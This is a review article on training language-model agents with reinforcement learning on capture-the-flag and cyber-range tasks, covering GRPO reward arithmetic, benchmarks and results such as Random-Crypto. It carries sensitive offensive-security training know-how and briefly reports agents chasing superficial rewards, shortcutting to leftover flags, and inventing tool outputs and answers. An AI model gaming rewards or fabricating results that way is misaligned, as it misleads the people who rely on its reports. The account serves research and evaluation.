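# Reinforcement learning of language-model agents on capture-the-flag and cyber-range environments

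## How an agent can learn from a hidden flag

Capture the flag (CTF) is a computer security exercise in which participants search deliberately vulnerable programs, websites or machines for a secret string of text, the flag. Participants solve a challenge by submitting its flag. The first widely recognised competition took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996, and schools, universities and companies have since adopted the format for teaching and practice. By 2023 researchers had begun giving these challenges to language models, at first to measure how well the models can hack and later to train them to hack.

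An agent can learn from capture-the-flag tasks because a computer can check a flag without human help, by comparing two strings. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model may make thousands of attempts at a task and each one needs a score. The scores determine which behaviour becomes more likely. Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) chose the format for their training tasks in *unix-ctf* because its reward is "mechanical and unambiguous".

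### One attempt, from task to flag

Suppose a challenge opens with this text: "The web shop on this machine keeps its orders in a database. One record is not an order. Find the flag, which has the form flag{...}." A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which some researchers call a harness. This is software that gives the model its tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. The machine in the challenge is usually a container, a lightweight isolated copy of a system that the scaffold can start fresh for every attempt.

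In its first response, the model writes a command to list the files. The scaffold runs it and returns the list, which includes a database file. The model opens that file as plain text and gets unreadable characters. It switches to a database program, reads the records and finds a customer whose name is a long run of letters and digits. The name looks like Base64, a common way of writing data as text, and decoding it yields flag{7d20c9e1}. The model submits the string, the scaffold confirms that it matches the flag, and the attempt ends.

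A turn is one model response together with the execution of its commands, so this attempt took five. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, also count several commands in one response as a single turn. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, commands and outputs. Scaffolds cut off attempts that run too long, but their limits differ. Bradway and colleagues allowed 18 turns in training, while Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, allowed 40. The scaffold also determines what the model can do and what feedback it gets. Normann and colleagues point out that if the scaffold changes between training and testing, a failure may come from the unfamiliar interface rather than a lack of skill.

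Some challenges have one fixed flag for everybody, while others generate a new one each time the container starts. This difference is important for training because a model can memorise a fixed flag but has to find a new one.

Organisers usually sort challenges into six categories:

- Cryptography: recover a message by exploiting a weakness in a cipher or in the way someone used it.
- Reverse engineering: work out what a compiled program does without its source code.
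- Binary exploitation, or "pwn": make a running program misbehave through an error in how it handles memory or input.
- Web exploitation: find and use a flaw in a website or web service.
- Forensics: extract hidden or deleted information from files, disk images or recorded network traffic.
- Miscellaneous: everything else, from scripting puzzles to odd file formats.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts 323 challenges in three common test sets, of which 167 are cryptography or reverse engineering and only 24 are web exploitation. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the first two categories.

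A cyber range is larger than a challenge. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page sheet from the US standards institute, describes a range as a simulation of an organisation's local network, with its systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. A challenge typically isolates one weakness in one program or machine. In a range, the agent may have to break into one computer, find a password there, use it on a second computer and continue until it reaches a target deep in the network. An early mistake can make every later step impossible, and the flag, if there is one, comes at the end of a much longer trajectory.

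### Observations, actions and a single reward

Reinforcement learning treats an attempt as a sequence of observations and actions. Before turn t the model has in front of it the task text and every command and output so far; call this sₜ. Its response is the action, aₜ. The model is then a policy, a rule π(aₜ | sₜ) that assigns a probability to each possible response. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, an early system that trained a model on CTF tasks, write the trajectory as

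τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T),

where each r is the reward for that turn. They add small rewards and penalties along the way. The plainest version has none of these, only a final score R(τ) that equals 1 if the agent submits the correct flag and 0 otherwise. The average score over many attempts is then the share of attempts that capture the flag, so maximising expected reward means maximising the success rate.

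Researchers call this a verifiable reward because an automatic check produces it, without judgment from a person or a second model. The reward is also very coarse. In the web-shop attempt, the final 1 applies to every turn, including the wasted second one. Kong and colleagues apply one trajectory-level value to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote. They exclude the terminal's output because the aim is to change how the agent acts, not to teach it to imitate a terminal. Over many attempts, useful commands appear more often in successes than useless ones do, and the model learns from that difference.

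The check also covers only the submitted string, so an agent that happens to find a copy of the flag left behind by mistake earns the same reward of 1 as an agent that carries out the intended attack.

### Three training methods that often share a name

Papers on "training agents with CTF challenges" use at least three different procedures.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example trajectories written by people or produced by a stronger model. It raises the probability that the model will write the same responses in the same situations, and the model makes no attempts of its own during this training.

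In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model makes many attempts, the researchers keep only those that reached the flag, and a learner is trained to imitate them. The two best-known projects in the field, CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, both work this way. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues had stronger models attempt challenges in real containers and fine-tuned smaller models on the successful runs. For Cyber-Zero, they replaced the containers with a language model that simulated the terminal. Both projects use the flag to select training data, but the learner gets no feedback on its own actions.

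In online reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes the attempts itself. The algorithm updates the model from both successes and failures, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts, so training covers the mistakes the model currently makes. Imitation learning may not cover them. If a teacher's trajectories never include opening a database as plain text, a model that imitates the teacher but makes this mistake has no example of what to do next. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters is called distribution shift, and Normann and colleagues give it as a reason for adding reinforcement learning after imitation.

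A formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models for mathematics, puts the methods side by side. In simplified form, each of them changes the model's parameters in the direction

average over trajectories of [ weight × ∇ log π(trajectory) ],

where ∇ log π(trajectory) is the change that would make the trajectory more probable. The methods differ in who produced the trajectories and in the weights.

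| Method | Who makes the attempts | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | 1 | 1, if the examples include any |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | A teacher, or an earlier version of the learner | 1 | 0 |
| Online reinforcement learning | The learner as it currently is | Positive | Usually negative |

Some training methods fall between these categories. *DeepSeekMath* also tests one in which the current model makes the attempts but learns only from the correct ones. Kong and colleagues call their first training stage "offline reinforcement learning". It uses no live machine and rewards the model for matching the commands in an expert's written walkthrough, so a model can be trained with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and still learn mostly to copy.

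In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiment with a small model on two mathematics benchmarks, training on fresh attempts by the current model worked better than training on attempts collected beforehand, but only later in training, once the model had moved away from its starting point. Adding graded and negative weights improved the results further. The tasks were school and competition problems with single written answers, so the experiment supports online training in general but does not measure its value for an agent at a terminal.

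### How GRPO scores an attempt

Most reinforcement learning on flags uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do from a given point, and rewards the model for exceeding that estimate. The second network is typically about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO drops it and has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt is then scored relative to the others from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

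For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score of attempt i, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a trained model that graded answers. With flags they are simply 1 or 0, the binary form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out for answers that an automatic verifier accepts or rejects.

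Take eight attempts at one challenge, of which one captures the flag. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. The variance is 0.125 × 0.875 ≈ 0.109, so the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt gets

(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

and each of the seven failures gets

(0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the responses in the successful trajectory considerably more likely and those in each failed one slightly less likely. If four of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If seven succeed, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success only +0.38. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to whichever outcome is unusual for that task, so a rare capture of a hard flag counts for more than a routine one. Some implementations, including Normann and colleagues', don't divide by the standard deviation. With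 rewards of 1 and 0, a single success in eight attempts would then get an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125.

The algorithm does not apply the advantage without limit. For every token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated model and under the model that made the attempt, and then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number. Once a token from a successful attempt has become more likely by the factor 1 + ε, a further increase earns nothing, and the reverse holds for tokens from failures. One lucky trajectory cannot overturn the whole policy in a single update. The original version also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy of itself, though Bradway and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

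If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator in the formula 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) call such tasks zero-variance prompts in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*.

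Much of GRPO's success may come from ignoring prompts on which every response is wrong. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributed the algorithm's main advantage to discarding these prompts, more than to normalising rewards. In the same study, training on successes alone was competitive with GRPO. This is in tension with *DeepSeekMath*'s finding that negative weights help, so it remains unclear how much agents, including those trained on flags, gain from their failures.

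### The arithmetic of rare success

If an agent captures a particular flag with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is about 0.85 for p = 2% and 0.43 for p = 10%. All eight succeed with probability p⁸. Neither kind of group is informative, so the informative share of groups is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no flag | Groups with eight flags | Mixed groups, which teach something |
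|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | about 0% | 4% |
| 2% | 85% | about 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 43% | about 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 90% | about 0% | 43% | 57% |

At a 2% success rate, a hundred groups make 800 attempts, and about 680 of them are in groups that find no flag. With a limit of 40 turns per attempt, those 680 can use up to 27,000 turns of model computation and command execution without changing the model. This is the sparse reward problem, in which the untrained agent earns the reward so rarely that most attempts teach it nothing. Imitation does not face the problem in the same form, because a researcher can collect a few hundred successes before training on them.

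The table is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes that every challenge is equally hard. If the agent always solves two of a hundred challenges and never solves the other 98, its average success rate is again 2%, but no group contains both successes and failures, so GRPO has no learning signal. The signal depends on how many challenges the agent solves only some of the time.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but the improvement is slow. At a 2% success rate, going from eight attempts to twelve lowers the share of groups without a success from 85% to 78%. With 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the share is still 27%. *Minerva* (2026), which trained models to analyse information about cyber threats, reports that for one model, twelve attempts per prompt left fewer prompts without any success than eight did, but more than a method that supplied verified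 example answers.

The same waste occurs in other agent training. Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools and found that up to 80% of prompts gave no learning signal, partly because the model already handled some requests correctly every time. When hacking tasks give no signal, it is usually because every attempt fails. On a benchmark of vulnerabilities in real software, *Mastermind* (2026) calls the success-or-failure criterion "too sparse for GRPO" and replaces it with a scale of intermediate milestones. Other researchers first train the model to imitate successful runs, restrict training to easy challenges, or hide several flags in one container. All of these methods make it more likely that attempts at the same task will receive different scores.

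### Counting solved challenges with Pass@k

The usual measure of results is Pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. For example, an agent might get three attempts at each of four tasks and capture one flag three times, another once, and the other two never. It solved two of the four tasks at least once, so its Pass@3 is 50%. Its Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, is about 33% because four of its twelve attempts succeeded.

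The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@8 can be much wider. An agent that solves every challenge with probability 10% has a Pass@1 of 10% and an expected Pass@8 of 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%. The same share of its GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, so Pass@8 before training gives a fair idea of whether training on those tasks can get started.

Pass@k scores with different values of k are not comparable. Zhuo and colleagues report Pass@1 for Cyber-Zero, while Kong and colleagues report Pass@3. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) reports Pass@8 and a stricter measure, Maj@8, the share of tasks solved in at least five of eight attempts. On the paper's 50 hand-checked challenges, OpenAI's o3 model, which could run Python code, scored 92% on Pass@8 and 38% on Maj@8.

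Training can change one of these scores without changing the other. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the majority-vote score on its mathematics benchmarks, in which the model's most common answer counts, but not Pass@k. The paper interprets this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding fundamental ability. For an agent trained on flags, a higher Pass@1 with an unchanged Pass@8 would similarly suggest that it had become more reliable on challenges it already solved occasionally. A higher Pass@8 is stronger evidence of new ability, but it isn't conclusive, because an untrained agent that solves a challenge once in a hundred attempts will usually fail all eight.

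## Flags as tests, 2024 to early 2025

Researchers first used flags to measure language models, not to train them. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) raised the idea of training in *NYU CTF Bench*, noting that models could attempt challenges repeatedly, "with success serving as a signal for model improvement". They did not try training models this way.

### Four sets of challenges

InterCode-CTF appeared in 2023, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) calls it the first interactive CTF environment for language agents. It contains 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023) defines each challenge as an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The agent works in a Linux shell inside a container and submits a string as its answer. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) describes how the evaluator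 then returns a reward that depends on whether the string is correct, so the software already produced the reward that reinforcement learning needs. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges. *Language Agents as Hackers*, the workshop paper on the benchmark, concluded that models had rudimentary security knowledge but could not perform multi-step tasks without further work.

Much of that weakness came from the scaffold. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) began with a scaffold close to the original, which allowed ten turns and cut each command's output to 500 characters. Agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 challenges the team kept, with ten attempts at each. The team then gave it more turns, its full history, extra security tools and a prompt that made it reason before each command. It then solved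 79 with five attempts at each, and 81 (95%) when OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plan. The team did no training, so a low score on a flag benchmark can reflect a poor scaffold as much as a weak model.

NYU CTF Bench is harder. Its challenges come from CSAW, a student-run competition at New York University. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and checked by hand that 200 of them, from 2017 to 2023, still worked. GPT-4 solved only 10 of the 200, even with five attempts at each. The two open models tested, Mixtral and LLaMA 3, solved none.

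Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wanted challenges that were harder and too recent for models to have seen in training. They point out that Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 CSAW finals but scored nothing in the 2023 finals, which came after its training data ended. Their benchmark has 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Each challenge has an objective measure of difficulty, the fastest human team's solve time in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. By comparison, the challenges in InterCode-CTF took its authors 3.5 minutes on average.

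The best model on Cybench in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, captured 17.5% of the flags in single attempts. Without guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The guidance was a series of subtasks leading up to the flag, each a question with a fixed answer, such as which file contains the login details. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of the subtasks on average but captured only 10% of the flags when it worked without them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the questions reveal part of the solution, but they suggest that agents could do many of the individual steps in challenges that a score of 1 or 0 would record only as failures.

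*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) also gives partial credit, and its tasks are closer to penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Of its 33 tasks, 22 resemble exercises from a security course and 11 use publicly known flaws in real software. The agent has its own machine on a small virtual network and must find the target before attacking it. Success means reading a flag, but each task also has a list of milestones, and the progress rate is the share of them the agent reaches. One simple task, in which the agent gets in through a weak password, has eight milestones, from locating the target to submitting the flag.

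An autonomous agent running GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks, including only one of the 11 with real flaws. On the tasks it failed, it reached 39% of the milestones on average. When a person split the work into smaller steps and guided the agent through them, the success rate rose to 64%. Milestones are harder to check than flags because there may be several valid ways to reach one. Gioacchini and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs and decide which milestones the agent had reached, with a person correcting its errors. A training reward based on their progress rate would therefore be less reliable than one based on a string comparison.

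| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Level | Tasks | Usable in later studies | Best early result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF | High school | 100 | 91 | GPT-4, 40% |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW | University | 200 | 192 | GPT-4, 5% in five attempts |
| Cybench | Four competitions | Professional | 40 | 40 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17.5% |
| AutoPenBench | Made for the benchmark | Course exercises and real flaws | 33 | – | GPT-4o, 21% without human help |

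The usable counts for the first three come from Zhuo and colleagues, who could not get the other 17 challenges to run. Other researchers excluded different tasks, so percentages from different papers often have different denominators. On InterCode-CTF, for example, Google DeepMind counted 81 tasks and Turtayev's team 85.

### EnIGMA and the gap between proprietary and open models

Many command-line programs keep running and wait for further instructions, including debuggers, which let a user pause a program and inspect its memory, and programs that connect to remote servers. A scaffold that runs one command at a time and waits for it to end handles such programs badly. EnIGMA, which Abramovich and colleagues released in September 2024, gave the agent interactive tools for debugging and for connecting to servers. It solved 72 of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges. Turtayev and colleagues later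 did better without interactive tools, which suggests that the easy challenges did not require them. Their result does not show whether the tools help with harder binary-exploitation tasks, where a debugger is more useful.

EnIGMA performed well only with proprietary models. Zhuo and colleagues think this was because open models were worse at planning and using tools over many turns, and had almost no suitable training data. EnIGMA stopped each attempt after $3 of model use, which gave cheap models more turns than expensive ones. To compare models more fairly, the team built a modified scaffold, EnIGMA+, that stops after 40 turns. It also runs challenges in parallel, which cut the time to run an evaluation of more than 300 challenges from 1–3 days to under five hours.

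With EnIGMA+, Zhuo and colleagues measured these success rates for single attempts in 2025:

| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (proprietary) | 85.7% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (open) | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

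The largest open model in the table nearly matched the proprietary ones on two benchmarks and fell far behind on the third. The smaller Qwen models were well behind on all three. This was a problem for academic researchers who wanted to train on flags, because they can only retrain models whose weights are public, and usually only small ones. Qwen3-8B, with eight billion parameters, captured about three of the 192 flags on NYU CTF Bench. A model like that would learn almost nothing from GRPO there, because every attempt in nearly every group would fail.

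All these scores are now out of date. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, cite a single-attempt score of 93% on Cybench for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and describe CTF benchmarks as close to saturation. The older sets remain useful for small models. In September 2026, *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* used InterCode-CTF to test models that run on local hardware.

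### Why there was nothing to train on

None of the three public CTF benchmarks came with separate training tasks, and training on the test challenges would have made the scores meaningless. Thousands of other challenges had appeared in competitions, but few still worked. Organisers typically run the vulnerable servers only during the event and do little to maintain them afterwards. Often only the files survive, without the server that participants attacked.

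Even curated challenges can stop working over time. Turtayev's team dropped twelve InterCode-CTF tasks because they relied on internet resources that were no longer available, and another because a website had changed and no longer matched the flag. Shao and colleagues found that older CSAW challenges needed specific, outdated versions of software. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solver for each Cybench challenge, and they run the solvers automatically to confirm that every task still works. That effort is reasonable for a test set of 40 tasks but harder to justify for a training set, which needs hundreds or more.

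Zhuo and colleagues report that rebuilding a single challenge by hand can take even an expert up to an hour, a rough estimate based on one team member's attempt. At an hour each, 500 challenges would take about three months of full-time work. The same team removed this obstacle in 2025 by automating the building of containers.

### Reinforcement learning in simulated networks

Since 2019, another group of researchers had avoided the problem by using reinforcement learning to train attackers in simulated networks, which exist only as data inside a program. The most widely used simulator is NASim (2019). Microsoft's CyberBattleSim (2021) models how an attacker moves from one computer to the next, and CybORG (2021) puts attackers and defenders in the same network. The learner is usually a small neural network that can't process language and picks each action from a fixed list.

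CyberBattleSim shows how abstract these actions are. As *DefenderBench* (2025) describes it, the network has a fixed layout, each computer has certain vulnerabilities, and the attacker tries to take over as many computers as possible. One of the three types of action is a local exploit, which might stand for searching a computer's command history for passwords. The agent selects the action and the simulator works out the result, so the agent does not have to find the file, read it or recognise a password.

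Work of this kind continues. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026), in *NASimJax*, rebuilt NASim to run on graphics processors. Their agent can scan a computer in four ways, exploit a vulnerable service to get in, or exploit a vulnerable process to gain higher privileges. Every action names a target, so the size of the list is

computers × [scans + operating systems × (services + processes)].

Four scans, two operating systems, three vulnerable services and three vulnerable processes give 4 + 2 × (3 + 3) = 16 actions per computer. A network of 16 computers therefore has 256 actions, and a network of 40 has 640. An agent at a shell has no such fixed list, because it can write any command or program.

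The rewards are also much denser than a flag. The agent loses 1 point for each scan and 3 for each exploit, which discourages it from trying exploits blindly. It gains 1 point for each newly discovered computer and 50 for gaining the required privileges on a sensitive one. The simulator's speed makes up for much of the remaining difficulty. It reaches 4 million steps per second during training, up to 80 times as fast as NASim, and Simon and colleagues trained on up to a billion steps. A language model is far slower because it has to generate text and wait for real commands to run.

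Agents trained this way learn strategy: which computer to scan next, when they know enough to attack, and which machine opens a route to the rest of the network. Simon and colleagues generated a new network for each episode, so the agent could not memorise one route, and then tested it on unseen networks. Performance depended heavily on the choice of training networks. Agents trained on sparsely connected networks did best, even on networks with more connections than any they had trained on, probably because the easier cases let them build skill gradually.

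When the training networks were dense, the method of choosing the next one mattered. On networks of 26 computers, agents with a memory component solved more than 90% of the tests if training returned to networks on which they still had the most to learn, but only about 19% if the training networks were drawn at random. Large networks remained a serious obstacle. In a separate experiment with 40 computers, two standard algorithms solved about 37% and 15% of the networks, and the team considers that neither learned a meaningful policy.

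These skills did not carry over to real shells, mainly because the simulators leave out much of the work that an agent has to do there. In NASimJax, "exploit this service" is a single action. On a real machine, the agent also has to find the right tool, set its options, read error messages and try again. In AutoPenBench's tasks with real flaws, once GPT-4o had recognised the vulnerable application, it usually chose the right exploit, which a simulator would have counted as a success, but it often set the parameters wrongly.

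Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues state that such abstract actions do not transfer to production systems, but this is a judgment from their literature review, and they did not test it. The extensions NASimEmu and PenGym connect simulated training to virtual machines, so some transfer is possible when other software turns each action into real commands, though the policy does not learn to write those commands. Simon and colleagues do not claim that their agents would work on real networks.

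Researchers have also put language models in these simulators. *DefenderBench* turned CyberBattleSim into a text game, but only to test models. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024), a literature review, describes similar experiments in a simulator called NetSecGame. Rigaki and colleagues went further in 2024 with Hackphyr, a seven-billion-parameter language model they trained to play the attacker in NetSecGame. This early work only partly connected the two lines of research, because the team used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning and the model still chose among abstract actions such as scanning a network or exploiting a service.

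## The first reinforcement learning on flags, 2025

*CyAgent*, Li's Stanford student project from spring 2025, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, on Cybench challenges in live containers. Li made the task easier by asking for the answer to the first of a challenge's guiding questions, such as which file is missing, instead of the flag. The model earned 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else.

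The model made about 80 attempts over three hours, and all scored 0. Li then rewrote the prompt, telling the model to work on the first question only and to submit as soon as it knew the answer. Roughly 350 more attempts over eight hours also scored 0, and training on two other challenges produced only 0s as well. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has only about a 3% chance of failing 350 times in a row, so the true success rate was probably below 1%.

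Some failed attempts came close to succeeding. In one, the model had to name a missing Python file. It ran the program and saw an error about a missing module called "secret", but then it looked for "secret.txt", although the question showed that the name ended in ".py". It finished by repeating an earlier command. An all-or-nothing reward gives this attempt the same 0 as one that never opens a file. Li thought a larger model or much longer training might help, since each attempt took over a minute. Two other projects in 2025 used easier tasks and added reward shaping (extra rewards or penalties for intermediate behaviour).

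### Random-Crypto and its generated ciphers

In June 2025, Muzsai and colleagues published Random-Crypto, a program that generates cryptography challenges by filling templates with random values. It covers 50 types of task. Many use classical ciphers or simple encodings, such as shifting every letter by a fixed number of places. Others misuse modern cryptography, for example by building encryption keys from primes that are too small or using random numbers that an attacker can predict.

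To make a challenge, the program picks a type, draws a random key and a random flag, and encrypts the flag. A language model then adds a background story of at most 30 words. The solver receives everything it needs as text, so there is no server to maintain. Muzsai and colleagues generated 5,000 challenges for training without checking them individually, and kept 50 hand-checked ones for testing.

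The team used online reinforcement learning with GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open eight-billion-parameter model. The model could run Python code up to four times per attempt. Each training step used eight attempts at each of four challenges, for about 8,000 attempts over 250 steps. To save memory, they froze the model's original weights and trained small matrices added to them.

In one attempt, the model's code tried to build a list of every possible six-character string, which used up the memory and crashed the container. Muzsai and colleagues recommend strict time and memory limits for any server that runs a model's code.

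### Small rewards that compete with the flag

Llama-3.1-8B rarely found a flag before training, so the team also rewarded behaviour that should lead to one:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Submitting the correct flag | 1.0 |
| Running Python code without an error | 0.5 |
| Writing a valid tool call | 0.2 |
| Giving the answer in the required format | 0.1 |

These values come from a later version of the paper. The first version gave 0.3 for running code. If each reward counts once, a perfect attempt earns 1.8 under the later values, and an attempt that does everything properly but finds no flag earns 0.8.

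In early experiments with harder challenges, Muzsai and colleagues report, the model settled too soon on a poor strategy by "prioritizing superficial reward types". The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. Suppose eight attempts at a hard challenge all miss the flag. All eight use the right format and make valid tool calls, but the code runs in only four of them. Those four score 0.8 and the other four score 0.3. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Four captures and four failures would produce the same advantages if the flag were the only reward. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small difference in reward count as much as a large one, and on this challenge it trains the model only to write code that runs, regardless of what the code does.

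Suppose that on an easier challenge, two attempts capture the flag and score 1.8, three run code but miss it and score 0.8, and three fail to run their code and score 0.3. The advantages are then about +1.61, −0.11 and −0.96. Training now slightly discourages running code that misses the flag, which had an advantage of +1 on the hard challenge. It still favors failed attempts that run code over those that don't, but it most strongly encourages capturing the flag.

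For this reason, the team trained only on 1,700 easy challenges, which a person could solve by hand in minutes. The team also had to stop the model from inventing results. Early in training, it often wrote working Python code and then made up an answer in the same response, without waiting for the output. This ended the attempt, even when the code would have found the flag. Muzsai and colleagues subtracted reward when an answer came immediately after a tool call. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a similar failure in EnIGMA, called soliloquizing. The agent makes up a tool's output without calling the tool, which a success rate alone cannot reveal.

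Format rewards can still help when bad formatting limits the model's performance. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trained tool-using agents in synthetic environments, tested a reward for correct formatting at each step. Without it, more than 20% of the agent's outputs still had format errors after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. Adding the reward reduced errors quickly, raised task completion and shortened attempts by about 27%. In Random-Crypto, careful prompting had made about 95% of tool calls valid before training, and that share did not change during training. Nearly every attempt earned the 0.2 format reward, so the model could learn little from it.

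Another option is to change how the algorithm combines rewards. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before combining them, and in tool-calling experiments this improved both correctness and formatting over GRPO. It would not remove the problem on hard challenges, though, because when no attempt finds the flag, the flag reward is the same for all of them and only the small rewards can still affect training.

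### Three runs and two baselines

Muzsai and colleagues trained the model in three ways: with hints about the solution, without hints, and with a curriculum that gave hints for the first 130 steps and none for the last 121. The first version of the paper reports the results as percentages of the easy test challenges. There appear to have been 17 of these. Spreading 5,000 training challenges evenly over 50 types gives 100 per type, so 1,700 easy ones would cover 17 types, and the reported percentages also fit 17 test tasks. As task counts, the results are:

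| Training | Solved at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) | Solved at least five times in eight (Maj@8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 (35%) | 4 (24%) |
| With hints | 15 (88%) | 7 (41%) |
| Without hints | 7 (41%) | 4 (24%) |
| Curriculum | 15 (88%) | 6 (35%) |

Without hints, 250 steps of reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve one more task. Pass@8 was 35% before training, so roughly two thirds of groups of eight attempts on tasks like these would contain no flag, leaving the small rewards to supply most of the signal. Hints made flags more common during training. It is unclear from the first version whether the model trained with hints also received them in the test. The curriculum result is more informative because the curriculum model reached the same 88% after 121 steps without hints.

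The average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 in all three runs, including the one that gained a single test task, so a rising reward curve is poor evidence that a model has learned to solve new challenges. Over the same period, the share of code that ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, and the share of answers that were correctly formatted rose from 40% to nearly 80%. With the first version's values, those two changes account for only about 0.09 of the increase. The rest presumably came from more flags on the training tasks and fewer penalties.

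The headline result is a rise in Pass@8 from 0.35, the untrained model's score on the easy challenges, to 0.88. Another table in the same paper gives the untrained model with Python a score of 0.10 on all 50 challenges, or five solved. The two baselines differ mainly in their tasks, but that does not explain the whole gap. The untrained model solved four challenges at least five times in eight in the easy set, but only one that often in the full set of 50. The baselines must therefore come from separate runs, perhaps with different prompts.

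The project website for *Random-Crypto* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) gives a third set of results, in which Pass@8 rises from 0.10 before training to 0.90 after it, and Maj@8 rises from 0.02 to 0.14. The Pass@8 figures cannot come from 17 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 17 gives 10% or 90%, but they would fit a rise from 5 to 45 tasks out of 50. The later version of the paper also starts its runs from 0.10, but it describes the tasks as the easy subset, and its introduction still gives a rise from 0.35 to 0.88.

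The label and the fractions support different readings of whether the 0.90 covers all 50 tasks or only the easy ones. If it covers all 50, the model solved at least 28 medium or hard challenges after training only on easy ones, which would be strong evidence of transfer to new types of cipher. If it covers only easy ones, the model solved new examples of types it had already practised, with different keys and flags.

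The trained model was unreliable. Its Maj@8 was 14%, compared with 38% for OpenAI's o3, which had a nearly identical Pass@8. A model that succeeded on 25% of its attempts at every challenge would have a Pass@8 of about 90%.

### Transfer outside the generator

The tests on other people's tasks show less. In the first version, Muzsai and colleagues used eight cryptography challenges from picoCTF. Pass@8 rose from 25% to 38% in all three runs, or from two challenges to three. No model solved any challenge in as many as five of its eight attempts, before or after training. The team took the increase as a sign of genuine skill, but acknowledged that the set was too small for firm conclusions. One extra solve could easily be luck, and it is odd that the run without hints did as well here as the other two after doing so much worse on Random-Crypto.

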